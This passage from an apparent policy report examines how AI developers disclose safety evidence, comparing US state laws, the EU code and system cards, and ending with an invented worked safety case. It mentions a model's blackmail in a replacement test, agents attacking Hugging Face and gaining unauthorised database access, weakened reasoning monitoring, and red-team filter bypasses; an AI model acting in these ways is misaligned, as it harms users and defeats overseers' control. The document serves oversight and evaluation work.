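Several safety researchers thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,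 welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme doesn't meet the promise.

The rule about employees' statements may matter most. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company hold back unfavorable testimony. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

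A developer can cite arrangements for independent review as evidence that it is open to scrutiny, but they provide evidence about safety only when the assessors report what they found.

### Why applicants hide gaps

A developer that admits a gap in its evidence invites questions about it. If the reviewer spends two months on a missing Portuguese test, for example, the developer loses two months of sales. The reviewer may never notice a gap that the developer does not mention.

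Lawyers worry that a gap register will look in court like a list of dangers the company knew about. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its safety record. The state's attorney general called the agents' attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Other developers have presumably wondered how their own incident logs would look if quoted in a complaint. But hiding a gap is also risky, because a court may be harsher on a company that knew of a danger and kept quiet.

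Companies have a reason to hide bad news from investors even after the regulator knows it, because the news can lower their share price. Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA (2015) compared companies' press releases with 61 letters in which the agency refused to approve their new drugs. The letters were confidential at the time, so investors and doctors had to rely on the companies' accounts.

The companies issued no press release about 11 of the letters, and the press releases about another 13 included none of the letters' statements. The letters contained 687 separate statements about problems with the applications, and the press releases included only 93 (14%). In 32 letters, the FDA asked for a new trial of safety or effectiveness, and the companies mentioned 19 of these requests. Seven letters reported more deaths among patients who took the drug, and only one company disclosed this.

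A company could leave out all of this without writing anything false, for instance by announcing that the FDA had asked for "additional information".

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of these letters, for drugs it had later approved. In September it added 89 for drugs it had not approved, and said it would publish new letters soon after sending them, with trade secrets removed. Anyone can now compare a company's announcement with the letter. This seems a better remedy than asking companies for franker press releases, because it doesn't depend on their cooperation.

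AI developers also worry that a frank report looks bad beside a rival's vague one. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 had often resorted to blackmail in a fictional test where it faced replacement, and many people on social media reacted with alarm. Today Headline's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* suggests that the backlash could make other companies less open. That is plausible, but the column's examples of thin or late reports from OpenAI and Google date from March and April, before the backlash, so they must have had other causes.

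### Rewards for self-reporting

Regulators can reward applicants for candour. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has rewarded candour since 1995 under its audit policy, which covers companies that find and report their own violations of environmental law.

A penalty for such a violation usually has two parts. One recovers the money the company saved by breaking the rule, and the other reflects how serious the violation was. The EPA waives the second part if the company found the violation through a systematic audit, reported it within 21 days, fixed it promptly (normally within 60 days) and met several other conditions. If the company meets all the conditions except the systematic audit, the EPA waives 75% of it. The company must also report the violation before the agency would probably have found it, and violations that caused serious harm don't qualify.

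The offer is attractive only if the chance of being caught is high enough. Suppose a factory saved $50,000 by breaking a rule and could be fined that amount plus $300,000 for the seriousness of the violation. If it reports itself, it pays $50,000. If it stays silent, it pays $350,000 if inspectors catch it and nothing if they don't. Silence is cheaper on average when the chance of being caught is below about 14%. The expected cost of silence is $35,000 at a 10% chance and $70,000 at 20%.

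Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) report in *Coerced Confessions* that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if the authorities had recently taken enforcement action against them. Leniency for facilities that disclose violations seems to work best alongside inspections.

It is less clear how much the EPA learns from the disclosures. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared the violations that companies reported with those the agency found itself. The reported ones tended to be minor, often involving paperwork, so companies may have been withholding their more serious violations. More encouragingly, Toffel and Short found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) that facilities that disclosed violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. But these companies volunteered, and might have improved anyway.

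A reviewer of AI systems could offer a similar bargain. A developer that reports a gap would at worst get a narrower approval, but the reviewer would refuse the application if an assessor found a gap that the developer knew about and left out. The EPA's experience suggests that the reviewer would have to send assessors often enough to make refusal a real threat. The reviewer should also expect developers to report small gaps first.

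### Telling the reviewer more than the public

The reviewer should receive everything, including the parts that would help an attacker or a competitor. The applicant can put those parts in confidential annexes and publish a version without them.

In the public version, the applicant should mark each redaction where it occurs and give the reason. METR judges redactions by four tests: how much the company removed, whether the stated reason is right, whether the company's interest outweighs the public's, and whether the missing text affects any of METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic made five redactions in its report on Opus 4.6. METR thought all five were reasonable, though it would have published some information from one. METR also corrected a label from "public safety" to "public safety and operational security".

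An applicant can usually remove the dangerous detail and keep the finding. The full submission for the filter might describe exactly how testers spread a request over several messages. The public version could read:

> When testers spread requests over several messages, 93 of 300 got through the filter. (We have removed the method because it would help attackers. The regulator and the independent assessor have it in annex C.)

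The public version must also lead to the same conclusion as the full one. One way to check is to ask someone who has read only the public version how safe the system is and what its main weaknesses are. If their answers differ from those of someone who has read everything, the applicant has removed too much. If the conclusion depends on secret evidence, the public version should state this, and an independent assessor should confirm that the evidence supports the conclusion. Anthropic did something like this in 2025, when it could not publish its estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4. On METR's recommendation, it told readers that it had shared the estimate with METR.

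Marked redactions show only what the company deleted from a draft, not information that was never in it. The report section that METR reviewed in May had no redactions for METR to judge, yet the section relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including the employee survey. A list of the unpublished documents behind each conclusion would address this problem, and an evidence register already contains most of that list.

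### Does openness backfire?

The risk that attackers will read about a gap is a good reason to withhold a working method, or to delay an announcement until the developer has fixed the problem, but it is a weaker reason to hide that the problem ever existed. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not run on its human-feedback platforms for eleven months. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The gap had ended in April, so attackers who read about it in August could no longer use it, but other developers could check their own systems for the same mistake.

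The other objection is that candour gets punished, and the coverage of this disclosure gives it some support. The Next Web ran the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A company that had the same gap but didn't report it would have avoided such a headline. Still, journalists were right to cover the disclosure, and a developer can't expect praise for admitting that a safeguard was off for almost a year.

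If Anthropic and its rivals all had to disclose the same things, being candid would put each of them at less of a disadvantage, because staying silent would break the rules instead of helping a company compete. California has begun to move in this direction with a law that, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), relies on developers to disclose their evidence and on government bodies to check it. Until such checks are routine, a reviewer who receives one submission that states 12 gaps and another that states none should probably be more suspicious of the second.

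## What AI developers must file and what they have filed

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that makes large AI developers publish a summary of their safety assessments when they release a model. The European Union asks for a fuller account, which goes to its own regulator. Unlike drug makers, developers don't have to wait for permission under any of these regimes. Under the state laws, they can publish the summary and release the model on the same day.

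### Who has to file

The three state laws share most of their wording. They apply to "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 calculations to train, including any later training. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue. A smaller developer of a frontier model only has to publish basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions.

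The safety duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the laws define narrowly. The definition covers only a single incident in which a model contributes materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model also has to contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A model that gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of patients, one at a time, would fall outside the definition, so its developer could comply fully without reporting any tests of medical advice.

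The European rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The experts who drafted the relevant chapter of the EU's code assumed that it would apply to 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement on a website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

### The four regimes side by side

California's law came first, as a milder successor to a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text.

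New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025 and the negotiated amendments to it in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Earlier drafts required outside audits, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

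SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also requires audits. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, but many of its duties begin a year later, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains.

In Europe, the AI Act sets the legal duties, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way of meeting them. Signing the code is voluntary. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties since 2 August 2026, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026).

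| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit duties from 2028 | Enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Main documents | A safety framework, and a transparency report at each release | The same | The same, with machine-readable summaries | A safety framework, and a Model Report for each model |
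| Who receives them | The public. Summaries of risks from internal use go to the Office of Emergency Services. | The public. Internal-use summaries go to an office in the Department of Financial Services. | The public. Internal-use summaries go to the state's emergency management agency. | The Commission's AI Office |
| Results | In summary | In summary | In summary | Yes, with reasons why the risk is acceptable |
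| Limits and uncertainty | Not required | Not required, but the office can consider further reporting duties | Not required | Assumptions and uncertainties behind forecasts, and conditions in which the justification would fail |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 | No yearly audit, but the AI Office can run its own evaluations |
| Maximum penalty for a misleading statement | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

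Article 101 of the European AI Act sets a penalty for providers that give the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request.

For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of revenue, while a fine of 3% of revenue is $300 million. The American fines alone are too small to deter a large company. If a court found that the company had misled the public about catastrophic risk, the lost customers would probably cost it more than the fine.

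### What a summary can leave out

At each release, a large developer in any of the three states must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in a system card. Here is an invented entry that might satisfy the wording:

> We assessed whether model 3.0 could help someone attack critical infrastructure. It did not reach our threshold. An outside firm carried out part of the assessment.

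The entry leaves out almost everything a reviewer needs, including the score and the threshold. The California and New York legislatures found that developers' voluntary reports were not consistent enough and called for "standardized" disclosure, but neither state's act sets a standard form for the results.

The ban on misleading statements may do more to make developers candid than the list of required contents. All three laws prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Suppose a filter that screens for weapons-related requests meets its limit on single messages but fails in conversations. A summary that reported only the single-message result would probably be misleading, because readers would assume it covered ordinary use.

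Complete silence about the filter is harder to challenge, because the state AI laws prohibit misleading statements and require certain summaries but contain no general duty to disclose everything material. American nuclear applicants, by contrast, can break their accuracy rule by omission alone.

The ban also exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer relying on this exception would want to show what it knew when it published. An evidence register with dates and sources would help, as long as the published wording matches it. If the register lists the conversation failure and the system card doesn't mention it, the register would be evidence against the developer.

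Developers can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Illinois requires the summaries in machine-readable form to "facilitate verification of model claims". A developer could comply by publishing a few vague paragraphs in a structured file, but a table with one row for each result, giving the version, the number of trials and the limits, would serve that purpose much better.

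### Plans that become binding

The framework describes how a large developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, secures its models, uses outside assessors and decides on releases. Most of it states what the developer intends to do, but under the state laws a developer can face the same fines for failing to comply with its own framework as for making a misleading statement.

Developers have a reason to write their frameworks vaguely, since an attorney general could hardly enforce a promise to test "as appropriate". New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California and Illinois require them to describe only how they approach it. New York's attorney general may therefore have better grounds for objecting to a framework that commits the developer to nothing.

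A developer can also change its framework, and then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Outsiders could rely for up to a month on a promise the developer has already dropped, so anyone who cites a framework in a submission should ask the developer to confirm that it is current.

Several companies had frameworks before any law required one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares eight developers and lists a framework for five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It lists none for the other three, the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

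In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit the Californian law and the European code. The document incorporates the relevant parts of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which remains the foundation of the company's approach and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

This is not improper, and a short document that follows the legal headings is easier to check. But the state may not be able to enforce a promise that appears only in the older policy. A reviewer who reads that OpenAI "has committed" to a safeguard should find out which document contains the commitment.

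OpenAI's processes under the newer framework apply to the covered models it has deployed externally. They apply to internal use only "in some cases", in connection with models getting round oversight. OpenAI says it expects its approach to evolve.

### Filings the public doesn't see

A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. All three states therefore require large developers to send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. In California the developer can choose another reasonable schedule by announcing it in writing, while in New York the office has to agree to the change.

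A developer must describe in its framework how it assesses internal use, but the word "any" limits the reporting duty to assessments it has made. If it made none that quarter, the state might receive nothing. Officials who receive nothing should ask whether the developer found no risk or didn't look.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents". These cover theft of a model, or loss of control over one, that leads to death or injury, and harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes. They also cover a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

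Many serious events don't meet this definition. According to the Carnegie Endowment's report on the Californian law, models have already gained unauthorised access to external databases. If nobody is hurt and the damage is below $1 billion, such a break-in counts as a critical incident only if the model also deceived its developer in the way described. Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month lapse in its filters against biological weapons, even though the lapse wouldn't count as a critical incident unless someone had used it to cause great harm.

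California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, starting when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Unlike the 30-day period in Anthropic's policy, this period can start before the company reaches a conclusion. In all three states, the deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

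Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records laws. California will start publishing anonymous totals in January 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. Confidentiality should make developers more willing to describe a problem frankly, but it also prevents outsiders from comparing what a company told the state with what it told its customers.

### The Illinois audit

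Illinois is the only one of the three to require independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as a large developer if that is later, a developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can read unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes under the act, although the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking.

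Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. The change resembles the step from a Type 1 to a Type 2 SOC report. If a developer states in its framework that a filter runs on every platform, a good auditor would ask for each platform's server records for the year. Such an audit might have caught a lapse like Anthropic's much earlier.

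The auditor judges whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's provisions on frameworks and disclosure, not whether the model is safe. A developer whose framework promises one English-language test can pass by running that test, even if many of its customers write in Portuguese.

However, the same part of the act also bans misleading statements. An auditor who checks compliance with that whole part would have to compare the developer's public claims about catastrophic risk with the test records. If auditors accept that job, the audit will cover much more than procedures. They may well resist, since the work requires more expertise and exposes them to more blame.

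The audit report must list material deviations and the reasons for them, assess the developer's internal controls, and describe the auditor's method and the information they reviewed. The description of the method is worth reading first because it will show whether the auditor examined logs or only read policies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

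State officials can request access to the report, but under the act they too see it "with redactions". An auditor might therefore base an important finding on evidence that nobody in government has seen.

### Europe's demand for a justification

Before placing a model on the market, a developer that has signed the European code identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The code, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's comparison, requires signatories to base decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether they judge the risks acceptable.

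A developer's framework must describe and justify the level of risk the developer will accept, normally as a series of tiers, and outline the safeguards each tier requires. The developer must finalize the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The two-week deadline has some of the benefit of setting a pass mark in advance, although a developer may know its test scores well before those two weeks begin.

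The Model Report then has to explain why the risks of this particular model are acceptable, and name the foreseeable conditions in which that explanation would no longer hold. For the filter in earlier examples, a developer might write:

> We accept this risk because filter 7 let through 3.0% of harmful requests in a large test, below the limit of 5.0%, and because the service takes one question at a time. The justification would fail if we allowed conversations, if we began to accept requests in Portuguese without testing the filter on them, or if anyone published a reliable way past the filter.

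Each condition is a defeater that hasn't come true yet. Naming the conditions forces the developer to work out which facts its conclusion depends on, and gives the AI Office a list of events to watch for. The developer needs to watch for them too, because the third condition could come true unnoticed if nobody at the company follows the forums where people share ways past filters.

A poor answer would be that the justification "would fail if the model's risk profile changed materially", which only means that the risk would be unacceptable if it became unacceptable. A reviewer can test a condition by asking what observation would show that it had occurred and who would make that observation.

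In other respects, the code groups existing measures with planned ones, though a reader needs to tell them apart. Under the code, a framework describes "implemented and planned" measures, but that phrase doesn't require the developer to show which are which. Developers should still label them and give a date for each planned measure. The code recognises that information about future developments and business activities may change, which is a reason for the AI Office not to count a plan as a safeguard.

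A complete European submission contains all four types of statement. Test scores are measured results, and the case for accepting the risk is an inference from them. In the framework, the developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier it has reached so far. This estimate is an expectation, and here the code explicitly calls for the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. The Model Report also specifies how the developer intends the model to operate, as GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains. Everything in that specification is an intention, so if it states that the model refuses to help with weapons, only a test can show whether the model does refuse.

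The code sensibly lets a developer reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". But the developer has to argue that they are, and a change of version or tools may have undermined them.

Signatories must also review their frameworks at least once a year after release, or sooner if they have reason to think the framework is inadequate. The review must record each time the developer departed from the framework and why. If further lapses are a risk, it must include a plan to correct them. The state laws don't require developers to list their own failures, although an Illinois auditor will have to list them. To make honesty easier, the code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

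The code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law. The AI Office can still demand documents from signatories, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures.

### Two statements in the GPT-6 Astra system card

The system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, is fairly open, but readers still have to do a lot to separate what was measured from what was intended. Martino Lena highlights two decisions in the card.

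OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so when the model declines a task in a test of dangerous skills, the testers can't tell whether it was unable or unwilling. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model could have done whatever it declined to do.

Suppose that in a hypothetical test, a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, tries but fails at 20, and refuses 50. Its score is 80% if refusals count as successes, 30% if they count as failures, and 60% (30 of 50) if they are left out. As with METR's treatment of cheating attempts, the scoring rule could determine whether the model crosses a safety threshold.

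The three counts were measured, and the 80% is inferred from them. For a developer that wants to show that a model lacks a skill, the inference is cautious about refusals, because it assumes the model could have done every task it refused. But some of the 20 failures might have become successes with better prompts or tools, and the 80% doesn't allow for that.

The rule can also make comparisons over time misleading. If the next model refuses 60 tasks instead of 50 and completes the same 30, its score rises from 80% to 90% without any gain in skill. To see this, a reader needs the three counts, which would fit on one line of the card.

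The second decision is harder to defend. OpenAI reported that monitoring Astra's reasoning, the text a model writes while it works on a problem, had become more difficult and less reliable. It released the model anyway, treated the model's underlying alignment (its tendency to behave as its developers intend) as the main safeguard, and stated that it would not accept any further loss in its ability to monitor the reasoning.

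| Type | What it covers | What a reviewer would want to see |
|---|---|---|
| Measured result | Monitoring became less reliable | How often monitors missed known misbehaviour, in this model and the previous one |
| Inference | Alignment can serve as the main safeguard | Which tests support this, and whether the model could recognise them as tests |
| Expectation | The model will behave as well for customers as it did in tests | Records from real use |
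| Intention | OpenAI will accept no further loss | The level that would stop a release, and who would decide |

OpenAI deserves credit for stating the gap. But the safeguard that weakened, monitoring the model's reasoning, isn't independent of the one that replaced it, the model's alignment. Developers check alignment partly by reading a model's reasoning, so when the reasoning becomes harder to monitor, the evidence for alignment also weakens. A submission that relied on alignment at that point would need other evidence, such as the model's behaviour in real use or an analysis of its internal workings.

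Like many intentions, the promise about further loss is unenforceable without a number. If monitors caught 90% of planted misbehaviour in one model, 80% in the next and 78% in a third, it would be unclear whether the last drop was a further loss or ordinary variation between tests. OpenAI could settle this before the next release by naming the test, the minimum score and the margin of error.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which disclosed the lapse in its biological filters, needs similar sorting. The length of the lapse and the numbers of people and exchanges involved indicate how many chances there were to misuse the model. A claim that nobody misused it would be an inference from a search of the exchanges. A search of about 133 million exchanges would have to be largely automated, so the inference would depend on how many harmful exchanges the search tool misses.

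As with the test environments that turned out not to be isolated, a statement that the filters covered all of Anthropic's platforms would have described only an intention until someone checked each one.

### Trust, then verify

The Carnegie Endowment's report, published on 10 November 2026, advises on how to put the Californian law into practice. It warns that governments may lock in bad rules if they regulate AI too early, but that people may be seriously harmed while governments wait for better evidence. It recommends letting developers design their own safety practices, making them disclose the evidence and having public bodies check it. The evidence should then help legislators write better rules.

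California has yet to make several important choices, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort the incident reports. The report also recommends that the state strengthen the supply of competent evaluators, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. Reports at release would come too late to warn the state about such automation, because the research would happen inside the company. The state would have to rely mainly on the summaries of internal use, and a great deal could happen in the three months between summaries.

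The plan is reasonable, but the law itself gives officials little power to carry out the checking part. California requires no audits, and the act gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand the records behind a summary or to test a model. The AI Office in Brussels can do both. Unless California finds another way to obtain records, its officials will mostly compare a developer's documents with one another. That can expose contradictions, but not a test that the developer ran badly or left out.

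The report discloses that several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in its advice. One member of the writing group is now at Anthropic, another is at the Office of Emergency Services, and one adviser is at OpenAI. These moves don't make the advice wrong, but they illustrate how few people have the necessary expertise, which will be a problem for Illinois when it needs independent auditors.

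### Making developers disclose their choices

Martino Lena wrote on 2 November that access to evidence is necessary but not enough. A safety claim also depends on judgements that no experiment can settle, such as what counts as harmful, when a test is conclusive and when to stop testing. Some parts of the European code require a justification, but developers still decide how much to justify and what counts as adequate. Other judgements look like technical details, so readers don't realise that someone made a choice.

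She proposes that the AI Office publish a standard list of the points in a model's life at which such choices arise. Developers would have to record what they chose at each point and the principle behind it. They could choose as they liked, but the office could compare companies and ask those that consistently differ from the rest why they do.

How developers score refusals would be an obvious entry on the list. If one developer counts refusals as successes and another counts them as failures, their scores on the same test mean different things, and a common list would show this difference. The proposal would also take little effort, since each of her examples comes from public documents and the office could draft a first version without waiting for developers.

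The taxonomy's main weakness is that a company can describe a choice without giving the real reason for it. A company that writes "We stopped testing when results had stabilised" could have been careful or could have run into a deadline. The taxonomy would be more useful if developers also had to report the date of each choice and whether they had already seen the results, as drug regulators require. Some choices are both technical and moral, and companies might argue at length about which of them belong on the list. The simplest solution is to include any choice that could change the conclusion.

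A list wouldn't give anyone access to the models either. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from Britain's AI Security Institute before release, then promised days later to admit outside evaluators. The company was free to decide both times. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers, which would remove that choice. Such teams could check whether the reasons a developer filed match those its staff discussed at the time.

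## A worked submission for an AI model

The case in this section is invented, including the developer, the regulator and all the figures about them.

A developer wants to release a general-purpose model to the public, and a national regulator has the power to refuse. The model knows enough biology to help someone make a dangerous pathogen, so the developer can't argue that it lacks the skill and has to show that its safeguards work. It has trained the model to refuse hazardous biology requests, a filter screens each request, and a team removes the accounts of people who keep trying. The draft submission covers all of this in one sentence:

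> Our robust safeguards prevent misuse, and offending accounts are removed within 24 hours.

The developer's files contain these facts:

- In March, 12 contractors made 600 attempts to get hazardous biology instructions from checkpoint 41, with the filter on. None succeeded. All the attempts were in English.
- The developer plans to release checkpoint 44 on 1 May. It has trained the model further since checkpoint 41 and has not repeated the test.
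- Staff ran 40 drills in which they had to remove a test account. They met their 24-hour aim in 31 of them (77.5%).
- Engineers plan to add a second filter next quarter.

The draft omits favorable evidence as well as unfavorable evidence. Six hundred attempts without a success is useful evidence, but a reviewer who reads only "robust" would not learn of it.

### Sorting the sentence

The word "robust" has to be removed because no record could show it. "Prevent misuse" is too broad because misuse includes fraud and harassment, which nobody tested. In the first step of the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom. Here, the developer might write, "The safeguards must stop a person without biology training from using our service to get instructions for making a dangerous pathogen."

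The second half of the sentence is false as written, because staff missed the 24-hour aim in nine drills. It also assumes that the developer notices every offending account, and it doesn't state when the 24 hours begin. According to the drill log, the 24 hours began in the drills when staff received an alert, so the drills didn't measure how long an offending account might go unnoticed.

The evidence register for the sentence needs six rows:

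| No. | Statement | Type | Source | Version tested | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None of 600 attempts in March obtained hazardous biology instructions. | Measured result | Test log 9, with all attempts and responses | Checkpoint 41, filter 1 | English only. The contractors spent 300 hours and used 40 basic methods, with 15 attempts at each. |
| 2 | Judging by row 1, fewer than about 0.5% of similar attempts would succeed (95% upper bound). | Inference | Row 1; statistical note 2 | Checkpoint 41, filter 1 | Assumes independent attempts. Does not cover attackers who share methods. |
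| 3 | Checkpoint 44 should refuse as reliably as checkpoint 41. | Expectation | Training lead's note of 30 March | None | Nobody has run the test on checkpoint 44. |
| 4 | Staff removed 31 of 40 test accounts within 24 hours of an alert. | Measured result | Drill log | Removal procedure, January version | Does not cover the time before an alert, or users who open a new account. |
| 5 | The developer aims to remove every offending account within 24 hours of an alert. | Intention | Account policy | See row 4 | Staff missed the aim in nine drills. |
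| 6 | The developer plans to add a second filter by 15 September. | Intention | Engineering plan | None | Nobody has built it yet. |

The only statement about checkpoint 44, the version the developer wants to sell, is the expectation in row 3.

### What 600 clean attempts allow

By the 3/n rule, no successes in 600 attempts gives an upper bound of about 0.5% on the success rate. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave a reminder of this rule to surgeons who were reporting no complications from keyhole operations.

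A developer that uses the standard error formula instead will get an error bar of zero, as if the test had proved that no attack can work. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend other methods for small tests, including one called the Wilson interval. For the removal drills, it gives a range of about 62% to 88% around the observed 77.5%. (Software often calculates two-sided intervals, which for 0 in 600 have an upper end of about 0.6%, so the submission should name the method.)

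The 0.5% bound applies to attempts like the ones in the test, and real attackers' attempts may be different. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Here, the fixed set is the contractors' attempts, none of which succeeded, and the bound is on the success rate across the wider population of similar attempts.

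The developer expects about 10,000 hazardous attempts a month after a public release. At the upper bound of 0.5%, about 50 of these would succeed. The true number could also be zero, and the test can't distinguish between the two. To lower the bound to one success a month, the developer would need about 30,000 test attempts with no successes.

Even 50 may be too low, because the 600 attempts weren't independent. The contractors tried 40 basic methods, such as pretending to be a vaccine researcher, and worded each one 15 ways. At worst, each method counts as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains, so the range is wide:

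| Assumption | Equivalent independent attempts | Upper bound | Successes per 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts are independent | 600 | 0.5% | Up to 50 |
| Correlation of 0.2 between attempts using the same method | 158 | 1.9% | Up to 190 |
| All 15 attempts at a method succeed or fail together | 40 | 7.2% | Up to 720 |

The developer can lower this bound without making more attempts. If the next 600 attempts test 200 methods three times each, the bound at a correlation of 0.2 is 0.7% instead of 1.9%.

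Attackers who share what they find create a further problem. Suppose one prompt in 2,000 works half the time and the others never work. A test of 600 random prompts would then have no successes about 86% of the time. But once somebody finds a working prompt and posts it online, half of the attempts that use it will succeed.

Jones, Tong and colleagues offer a partial remedy in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful response, even if it usually produces a refusal, and extrapolate from the ten highest estimates to the risk from a larger set of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Their method assumes that attackers draw from the same kinds of prompts as the testers and don't adapt, so it would miss a new technique.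 Still, the developer has the 600 attempts on file and could run each 100 times to see whether any sometimes works.

### Asking for less

The evidence doesn't support a public release of checkpoint 44. The developer could wait, or it could ask for something its evidence does support. Here it chooses a limited release of the version it tested, and writes this argument:

> We ask to offer checkpoint 41, in English only, to 200 research organisations whose identity we have verified, from 1 May to 31 July. We claim that a person without biology training is unlikely to get instructions for making a dangerous pathogen through this service. Such a person would first need an account at one of the 200 organisations, and would then have to get past the model's refusals and the filter. None of 600 attempts by 12 experienced contractors did so (row 1). The service will also suspend an account automatically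 after five blocked requests. We will test this by 24 April and will not open the service unless it works. The argument does not rely on checkpoint 44, the second filter or the removal of accounts within 24 hours. It would fail if anyone published a reliable way past the filter, if the service accepted other languages, or if an organisation shared its accounts.

The developer expects about 100 hazardous attempts a month from these customers, mostly by curious researchers. That would mean at most one success every two months at a 0.5% success rate, or about seven a month at 7.2%. These estimates give the regulator specific figures to discuss, though it may still find seven a month too many.

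The developer leaves out the 24-hour removals because they would add little protection even if staff were always on time. A user who tries once every five minutes can make 288 attempts in 24 hours. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 76%, compared with about 2.5% for five attempts.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) also concerns an imaginary developer, and a reviewer can compare its argument with this one. To rely on a test by hired attackers, that developer has to show that the test requests represent what real users would ask for and that the safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in use. It also has to show that the testers are more capable than the novices they stand in for and that the model behaves in the test as it would for customers.

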